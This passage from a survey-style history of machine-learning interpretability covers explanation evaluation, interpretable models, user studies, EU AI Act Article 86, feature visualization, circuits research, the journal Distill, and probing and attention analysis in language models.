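
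Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) turned to the problem of evidence. They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded tests use real tasks and the people who do them, such as doctors making diagnoses with a system's help.
- Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks and ordinary participants, who might try to predict a model's output from its explanation.
- Functionally grounded tests use no people and measure a stand-in, such as the depth of a decision tree.

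The simpler tests are informative only if their results carry over to real use. For example, a decision tree's shallowness is evidence that it is interpretable only if someone has shown that people understand shallow trees better. The randomization tests for saliency maps, introduced a year later, also needed no participants, but they checked whether a map depended on the model, not whether it helped anyone.

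Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and even where its outputs match, it may use different variables. Her example was ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, in which journalists fitted their own formula to the scores and found that it depended on race. COMPAS might have produced similar scores from age and criminal history in a way their formula could not represent.

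Rudin also denied that a readable model must be less accurate. DARPA had justified its program with a chart on which the most accurate methods were the least explainable, but the chart was "notional", not plotted from data. Rudin's group used the Broward County records to train a three-rule model that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The model predicted a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

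Her argument is strong for tables of meaningful variables, where Caruana's pneumonia model supports it, but weaker for photographs and text. In 2019 Rudin and colleagues published an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, and it was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But a convolutional network still determines which parts count as similar, and people cannot read that step. Nobody has built a readable model that performs like a large language model, so anyone who wants to know how large language models work has to study the networks themselves.

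### Do explanations improve decisions?

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how people use readable models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-input model's coefficients understood it better, in the sense that they could better predict its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's coefficients were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, for instance on apartments with an odd combination of rooms. The team thought the extra information had overloaded them.

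Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether a person and an AI could do better together than either could alone. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the participants, so that each could catch the other's errors. The three tasks were judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering law school admission questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

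That is a problem for the sequence DARPA's psychologists had proposed, because users trusted the AI more without getting better at judging when it was right. If an AI is right half the time when a user is inclined to overrule it, and explanations lead the user to accept its answer in ten more of those cases, the user will on average avoid five mistakes and make five others.

DARPA's own studies, which had about 12,700 participants, led to a more favorable conclusion. Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. He added that explanations helped only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. His slides give no effect sizes, so these findings are weaker evidence than the published experiments. Users' preference for explanations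 also does not show that explanations improved their decisions.

Later work suggests that the results differ partly because some explanations take more effort to check than others. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. They had little reason to check an explanation when doing so took as much work as solving the maze. Unlike a highlighted path through a maze, highlighted words in a law school question usually don't show whether the AI's answer is correct.

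### Article 86

The EU's AI Act of 2024 revived the idea of a right to explanation, this time in a binding article. Article 86 applies to decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk AI system and significantly affect a person in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit, and unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated. An employer could give much of this explanation without knowing what the network computes internally, for example by stating that it rejected every applicant who scored below 60.

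When Article 86 applies is complicated, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places the postponed requirements for high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, a company could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk and that it owes no explanation under Article 86.

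## Feature visualization, circuits and the journal Distill, 2009 to 2021

While lawyers and psychologists debated what kind of explanation people need, a smaller group of researchers studied the neurons of image networks one at a time. They wanted to describe what a neuron responds to in any photograph, whereas a saliency map concerns a single one. They then wanted to work out from the weights why the neuron responds that way.

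### Drawing an image that excites a neuron

In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and three colleagues at the University of Montreal described activation maximization, a way to make a picture of what a neuron responds to. It uses gradients with respect to the pixels, as a saliency map does, but it uses them to change the image. The procedure starts from random noise x, calculates how the neuron's activation a(x) would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

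x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. After many repetitions, the image activates the neuron far more than the initial noise did, and a person can examine the image. Erhan's team constrained only the image's overall magnitude, since otherwise the activation might keep rising as the pixel values grew.

That constraint is too weak for large image networks. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) showed that, without further constraints, the procedure produces noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron but don't resemble anything in a photograph. One cause seems to be that some layers skip positions or pool neighboring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Most notable papers on the technique therefore proposed a new constraint.

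Some researchers penalized differences between neighboring pixels or blurred the image at each step, although this also weakens real edges. Others shifted, rotated or rescaled the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. The strongest constraint is to search only the images that a second network, a generator trained to make realistic pictures, can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear whether a convincing detail came from the neuron or from the generator.

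Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied mostly on small random movements of the image. Before each of the 2,560 steps per image, they shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also represented the image as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, which reduced the fine noise.

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had used a different method in the same 2013 paper in which they covered patches of photographs. They took the photographs that most activated a neuron and projected its activation back through the layers to the pixels. The resulting pictures revealed gaps in the range of patterns that AlexNet's first layer detected. They made that layer's filters smaller and placed them closer together, and the network became more accurate. However, their backward pass discarded negative signals at each ReLU, as guided backpropagation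 later did, so their pictures may partly reflect edges in the photographs.

Activation maximization became famous in 2015 through DeepDream, by Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka at Google. They started from a photograph instead of noise and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, so that clouds turned into dogs and birds. The method also exposed a mistake in what the network had learned, as the generated images of dumbbells had arms attached, presumably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting the weights.

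Researchers can search a dataset for the photographs that activate a neuron most, but these photographs have many things in common, and only some of them affect the neuron. In an optimized image, everything except the starting noise is there because it raised the activation or a constraint favored it.

The two kinds of evidence work best together. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, a Google image network also called InceptionV1, the optimized image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, also optimizing them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur. Photographs from the dataset supported this reading, including one that activated the neuron and showed a spoon with a texture and color like dog fur.

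In announcing the article, Google Research (2017) described a progression across the network's layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts and whole objects. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, announced an article that combined feature visualization with attribution. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it showed the neurons active at each position as pictures, along with how much they contributed to each label. They also announced Lucid, a free library for making feature visualizations, with notebooks that anyone could run in a browser.

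In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues extended feature visualization to whole layers with the Activation Atlas. They recorded a layer's activations for a million images, arranged them on a map so that similar ones lay close together, averaged them within each cell of a grid, and drew a feature visualization for each average. The atlas suggested that patterns resembling a baseball counted toward the label "great white shark". When the team pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a gray whale, the network labeled the image a great white shark.

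### Testing neurons against named concepts

Someone still had to look at each visualization and decide what it showed. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated that judgment in a method called Network Dissection. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked the location of 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials, textures and colors. For each neuron, they found the threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions and marked the regions above it. They then compared those regions with the labeled regions for each concept, over the whole dataset:

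IoU = area in both sets of regions ÷ area in either set

A perfect match scores 1. The team counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. If a neuron's regions and the regions labeled "lamp" each cover 100 pixels and share 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.042, and the neuron counts as a lamp detector if no other concept scores higher. The method ignores weaker activations and any concept missing from the list.

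Bau and Zhou's team also tested whether individual neurons are special by comparing a layer's neurons with random directions in the same layer. The neurons matched concepts more often. Earlier researchers had found random directions just as meaningful as neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons, and admitted they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful ones.

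Been Kim and colleagues (2018) let the user choose the direction, in a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", the user collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, and records one layer's activations for each. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, represents stripes. For every zebra photograph, the user then calculates how fast the zebra score h changes as the activations a move along v:

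S = ∇h(a) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Any set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim's team repeated the procedure with many random sets and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from those of random directions.

They also compared TCAV with saliency maps on networks trained on images with captions printed on them. They measured how much each network relied on the caption and how much on the picture by removing the captions. TCAV's scores closely matched these measurements. People who saw saliency maps correctly identified whether the caption or the picture mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

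TCAV can detect only the concepts someone thinks to test. Its directions can also mix concepts. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the direction for stripes will partly represent fabric. Like an ordinary gradient, S describes only the effect of small changes.

### Features, circuits and universality

Olah moved to OpenAI and proposed a much more laborious project, which was to go through the InceptionV1 network neuron by neuron and explain how the weights connect the neurons. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, which Distill, the online journal that hosted the project, described as a manageable number for a group effort.

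Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to this project, a series of articles that began in March 2020. Olah coined it to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which were then losing credibility. In the opening article, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often single neurons, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
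- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even ones trained on different tasks.

The team called these claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form the way crystals do, was wrong.

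Many researchers doubted even the claim about features. Some had evidence that image networks rely mainly on texture. Ari Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that neurons responding selectively to one class matter no more to a network's accuracy than neurons that are harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues replied that they had studied neurons for thousands of hours and considered understandable ones typical. They acknowledged a serious exception in polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One such neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

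They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality. They found curve detectors in four well-known networks, including AlexNet, and in networks trained to recognize places instead of objects. They also found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which may help locate an object's edge against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen of these neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 and notes that the researchers would not have predicted them. If universality is false, a catalog of one network's features would be little help in understanding the next, and researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models.

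### Reading the curve detectors from their weights

The team's most detailed study concerned ten neurons in a layer called 3b, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation. They take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Leaving out its other inputs, a 3b neuron's activation at one position is

ReLU(b + Σ w × a)

where b is a constant and the sum covers every earlier detector at every position in a surrounding 5 × 5 grid. Each w is a weight, and each a is the activation of one earlier detector at one position.

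Olah and colleagues plotted these weights as small grids. For an earlier detector with the same orientation, the positive weights formed an arc in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. For an earlier detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc were negative.

A simplified example shows why this detects curves. Suppose five positions lie on the arc, each with a weight of +1 for the matching detector and −1 for the opposite one. A full curve activates the matching detector at all five positions and contributes 5. A line that touches the arc at one position contributes at most 1. A busy texture that activates both detectors everywhere contributes 5 − 5 = 0. The pattern of weights rotates from one 3b neuron to the next, along with the curve each neuron detects.

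This reading of the weights simplifies the network. InceptionV1 reaches the 5 × 5 grid in two steps with a ReLU between them, and the team multiplied the weights of the two steps together, ignoring the ReLU. They also left many smaller weights unexplained.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) therefore also tested the neurons' behavior. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the ten neurons. Nearly everything that activated it strongly was a curve, but the neuron usually fired weakly or not at all. When the team weighted each image by its activation, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total.

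Cammarata and colleagues explained the rest as noise and faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and attribution images revealed curves in many of the pictures he had labeled as unrelated. This is plausible, but the people deciding which faint curves were real also believed in curve detectors. Tests with computer-drawn curves did not depend on such judgments. In these tests, the neuron's activation rose up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and it fell as the curve rotated away from the preferred orientation. The tests also revealed a weakness, since barely perceptible changes to a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

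The team then set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the handmade neurons responded approximately as the originals did to drawn curves across a range of sizes and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, because neurons built from an explanation that left out an essential step would not have worked. But the match was approximate, and the original neurons could still behave differently on photographs.

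Larger circuits seemed to follow the same logic. One neuron in a later layer detects cars. It has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its grid and from wheel detectors at the bottom, and it also takes input from car-body detectors. In another circuit, separate groups of neurons detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two groups inhibit each other, and both feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

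A later discovery supported the idea that features are directions. The ten curve-detecting neurons cover orientations unevenly, leaving gaps that Cammarata and colleagues had noticed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split a layer's activations into a larger set of features, and found additional curve detectors in the gaps that no single neuron had revealed.

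The main problem was the amount of work. Cammarata and colleagues had expected to understand the curve detectors in a week, but they spent months on ten neurons, about 0.1% of InceptionV1. They attributed most of this effort to unusual rigor and said that a feature visualization and some example photographs usually reveal a neuron's main function within seconds. The detailed evidence therefore covers a few families of neurons, while the claim that most of the network is understandable depends on much quicker judgments.

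### Neurons that respond to words and pictures

In March 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match images with their captions. They found neurons that responded to one subject in several forms. One fired for photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". They called these neurons multimodal and compared them to cells that neuroscientists had reported in the human brain in 2005. One of those cells responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

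If the same neurons respond to an object and to its name, then writing a name on something might mislead the model. Goh's team attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and the probability CLIP gave to "iPod" rose from 0.4% to 99.7%. Studying the neurons had suggested a failure that nobody had reported, and the experiment confirmed it. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the neurons, because the team changed the image and not the activations. They also found troubling associations, such as a neuron that responds both to images of the Middle East and to terrorism.

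### Do the pictures help people, and can they mislead?

Critics suspected that researchers published only their clearest visualizations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this suspicion and the more basic question of whether the images help anyone predict what a network does. They studied feature maps, each showing one learned pattern's activations across the whole image.

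Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated one of InceptionV1's feature maps and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the reference images were synthetic, made using the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, participants were right 82% of the time. When the references were real photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

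That experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 found a larger gap, 72% against 91%. When people saw a single reference image, the figures were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than other people. Scores were slightly higher for hand-picked feature maps than for random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, so selective publication does not explain much. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had in any case put images for every channel of the network in an appendix.

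Borowski and colleagues made prediction as easy as possible by pairing photographs from opposite extremes, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. The task may also favor real photographs. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs and wrongly concludes that a fur neuron detects dogs will usually still choose correctly, because the photographs that activate the neuron most also tend to show dogs. Optimized images are meant to correct this mistake, but the experiment did not measure whether they do. The team responded to the charge of unfairness by arguing that people mainly want explanations of how networks handle natural images.

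Olah and colleagues had also argued in advance for testing whether particular statements about a network are true, rather than whether a method is useful, which is what user studies measure. They proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims that experiments could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

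Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the pictures are reliable even as evidence about the network. They first built networks that make the method produce misleading images. Optimization starts from noise and never produces anything quite like a photograph, so a small classifier can distinguish its images from real ones with 99.49% accuracy. The team connected this classifier to a neuron that responds to feathers. The neuron still responded to feathers in photographs, but during optimization the classifier switched it to a different signal, and the visualization showed a donut. Dylan Slack's team had used the same kind of trick to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

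With this approach, the researchers could make neurons' visualizations show the Mona Lisa, or swap the visualizations of an entire layer. The swap lowered InceptionV1's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, a different method made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy. A company could therefore choose what its model's feature visualizations showed to a regulator who relied on them.

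Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, because researchers who visualize their own networks have little reason to fear sabotage. They compared the activations produced by a class's visualization with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and higher in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualization that raised the network's cat score produced activations about as similar to a cat photograph's as a pizza photograph's might be.

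This result casts more doubt on visualizations of whole classes than on the curve detectors, because the test covered only neurons in the final layer. A curve neuron is a few layers from the pixels, and the evidence for it includes its responses to photographs and drawn curves, its weights, and a handmade copy.

The team also proved that, without further assumptions about a neuron, knowing exactly which images activate it most and least does not improve worst-case predictions of its response to other images. If its activation ranges from 0 to 1, no prediction rule has a lower worst-case error than always guessing 0.5. Like the impossibility theorems for attribution, which Blair Bilodeau also helped prove, this is a worst-case result, and trained neurons may be much more predictable.

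Geirhos and colleagues still considered feature visualization useful for exploration, but they advised against using it to confirm a hypothesis and recommended combining it with other methods, including photographs from the dataset. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had written in 2017 that feature visualization alone would never give a satisfactory understanding, and *Zoom In* treated it as one of seven kinds of evidence. The two sides disagree more about how much a visualization can prove. Olah and colleagues held that it establishes a causal link, because everything in the image was added to excite the neuron. That is true of the optimized image, but the same features may not excite the neuron in photographs.

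### Distill and its editors

The circuits articles needed a publisher that supported interactive diagrams, because readers had to rotate curves, inspect weights and compare hundreds of small pictures, which a PDF does not allow. Olah and Shan Carter had helped to found Distill, a peer-reviewed online machine learning journal with such diagrams, which formally launched in March 2017. Its home page advertised $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations. According to the encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)*, its founders were Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research. The entry also describes criticism from The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, which called the launch overhyped and pointed out that most of the authors worked at Google.

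Distill's editors (2018) counted more than a million readers in a little over a year, and the journal's papers averaged 23 citations each. That average placed it among the top 2% of journals in a standard index, though the editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair because a small journal can more easily publish only influential papers.

Distill's editors selected articles and also helped authors with diagrams, writing and the presentation of the science. Some early articles each took more than 50 hours of this unpaid work. The arrangement was awkward because editors might have to reject an article after spending weeks helping its author. Some authors offered editors co-authorship, which would have rewarded the work but made it harder for them to judge the article independently.

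The editors also wrote a noticeable share of the articles, and critics accused the journal of promoting its own staff. *Feature Visualization* had three anonymous reviewers, and the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow stepped in to manage the review. The circuits series had a less formal process. Authors proposed articles in an open chat channel, which had more than 600 members by early 2021, and earlier contributors to the series decided which to include. If they disagreed, an uninvolved editor decided. Distill labeled the series early-stage exploratory research and invited critical comments from experts in neighboring fields.

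On 2 July 2021 Distill stopped accepting submissions for a year, and the hiatus later became indefinite. Distill's editors (2021) wrote in the announcement that the volunteers were burned out and the review process had become slow. They also no longer believed in the journal's original purpose of winning academic credit for interactive articles and explanations. They wrote that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that publication in a journal did not persuade conservative ones. They now expected most authors to publish such work on their own websites.

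Academic researchers were divided over the circuits work. Borowski's team cited it as a leading example of the view that people can rigorously study the features inside a network, but also cited critics who thought interpretability research relied too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable hypotheses. Olah and colleagues acknowledged the worry that their field was too qualitative to count as science, and replied that the discovery of cells had also been qualitative.

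AI safety researchers were more enthusiastic. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Evan Hubinger praised *Zoom In* for making concrete, testable claims that a field could build on. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the approach crucial and new within computer vision. But in 2021 the project's researchers turned from images to language, where other scientists had been studying neurons, attention and internal representations since at least 2016.

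## Probing and attention analysis in language models, 2016 to 2021

Most scientists already studying language models worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. Engineers had built older NLP programs around grammatical concepts such as noun, subject and clause. Neural networks performed better without being given these concepts. Much of the new research tried to find out how the networks captured them, according to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018).

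At first the researchers mainly studied LSTMs. Like Elman's network, an LSTM processes a sentence word by word, but it has extra components that control what the hidden state keeps. In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues tested whether LSTMs could make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "is" instead of "are". Such tests measure behavior, so they cannot show how a network keeps track of the subject.

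In October 2018 Linzen and two other researchers held the BlackboxNLP workshop on this kind of question. It received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, 2019). Mario Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award. They trained a classifier to read from an LSTM's hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural. When the classifier was wrong, they shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that would correct the answer, and the LSTM's own predictions improved. Most work of the period stopped after training the classifier. In 2020 the main NLP conference, ACL, gave interpretability its own track, which Saphra and Wiegreffe take as a sign that the field had become mainstream.

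### How a probe works

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of BERT encodes parts of speech. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained largely by hiding words in a text and having the model fill them in. The researcher freezes BERT's weights, runs it on sentences whose words people have labeled as nouns, verbs and so on, and records the layer's activations h for each word. A small classifier then learns to predict the labels from the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

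ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

Training determines W and b, and the softmax function turns the scores into a probability for each label. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. Freezing BERT matters because further training could add the information the researcher is looking for. TCAV had used a similar classifier to find a direction for stripes in an image network.

### Grammar and meaning in BERT's layers

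In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to find where BERT encodes different kinds of linguistic information. Each probe received activations only for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. In one measurement, the probe learned how much weight to give each layer. In another, they gave the probe one more layer at a time and recorded how much its score rose.

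Both measurements put the tasks in the same order. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers had traditionally arranged separate programs for these tasks in much the same order.

The order is better supported than any claim about a particular layer. In the 24-layer version of BERT, probe performance usually improved most as layers 1 to 7 were added, but the weights the probes learned to give each layer were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues thought the early gains came from easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. Individual sentences could also depart from the order. For "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto as a place, and changed the label to an organization, the sports team, only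 after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the structure of whole sentences in the form of parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef has no food, not the store. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef".

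The structural probe is a single matrix B, which transforms the activations so that distances between words match distances in the tree:

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words, and training adjusts B to make d² as close as possible to the number of links between them. Squared distance suits trees because, if every link has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

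For a new sentence, the researcher calculates d² for every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. If d² were 1.2 for chef–was, 2.9 for chef–store and 4.1 for store–was, the tree for these three words would keep only the first two links.

On newspaper sentences, this procedure recovered 82.5% of the links from one layer of BERT. By comparison, linking each word to its neighbor got 48.9% right, and the same probe reached 59.8% on an LSTM layer with random weights. BERT's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but increasing the matrix beyond 64 to 128 dimensions did not help, so the grammatical information occupied a small part of the space. A similar probe recovered each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector.

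Later researchers confirmed and qualified the finding. *Derivational Probing* (2025) also found that recovery of the tree plateaus around BERT's middle layers. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored each grammatical relation separately in five models. The probes did well on set combinations, such as a passive verb and its auxiliary, but badly on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "The cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Accuracy also fell steeply over the first few words of distance between related words. A probe with an overall score of 82.5% can therefore still make frequent errors in the long sentences where grammar is hardest to guess from neighboring words.

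### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it might learn grammar from the labels instead of finding it in the model. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had found early evidence of this problem in 2018, when probes identified parts of speech quite accurately from an LSTM with random weights. The untrained network's hidden states still recorded which words were nearby, and the probes could learn to predict parts of speech from those words.

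*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Its control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used for parts of speech, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. The tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

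They tested probes on ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes had similar part-of-speech accuracy, but the one with 1,000 neurons learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not.

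Selectivity could also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe's slightly higher accuracy on the first layer might come from individual words being easier to identify there.

Control tasks assume that a model's activations cannot help a probe learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption after its new probe scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests had suggested that it learned the least on its own. If a probe learned the random labels without help from the model's activations, it should be able to learn them from any activations. The model's activations may have helped by making the words easy to tell apart.

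### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be simple. They defined the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a linguistic property T and a model's activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A weak probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so it underestimates how much information the activations carry about the property. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is, and there is no longer a distinction between a probe finding structure in the activations and learning the task itself.

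Their definition had the awkward consequence that BERT's activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself, because BERT computes them from the sentence. Information can be present but hard to extract, as in an encrypted letter. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that researchers needed a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

They also compared BERT with a control that represented each word without its context. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech than the control in only five of eleven languages. It yielded more about grammatical relations in all eleven, but at most 12% more. Part-of-speech tagging, one of the most common tests of a probe, thus revealed little about how models use context.

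In the same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how easily a probe can extract labels from activations by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, then retrain on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits at 0.99. The total is low if the probe learns quickly from few examples. Random tags take many bits because the probe has to learn each new word's tag separately. Voita and Titov found that this measure separated real tasks from control tasks even when accuracy did not, and that it depended less on the probe's settings.

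Their measure answers Hewitt and Liang's objection better than mutual information does, because it counts the effort of learning the task, which mutual information leaves out by definition. But even information that is easy to extract may play no part in the model's output, as Yonatan Belinkov emphasized in a 2022 review of probing. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy had trained models on data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the task, and probes still detected the property. Researchers were starting to test whether models used such information, through interventions such as amnesic probing and causal mediation analysis.

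### The attention debate

Attention seemed to offer a more direct view than probing, because attention weights are part of the model's calculation and reading them requires no extra classifier. For each position in a text, an attention head assigns weights that add up to 1 across the positions it can draw on, then outputs the weighted average of the information at those positions.

In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues examined all 144 heads in the smaller version of BERT. In one head, direct objects attended most to their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. Another head linked words such as "the" to their nouns 94.3% of the time. No head captured grammar as a whole, and the best one found the right word for 34.5% of all relations, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. In some layers, more than half of the attention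 went to a marker that separates passages, which the team interpreted as a way for a head to do nothing.

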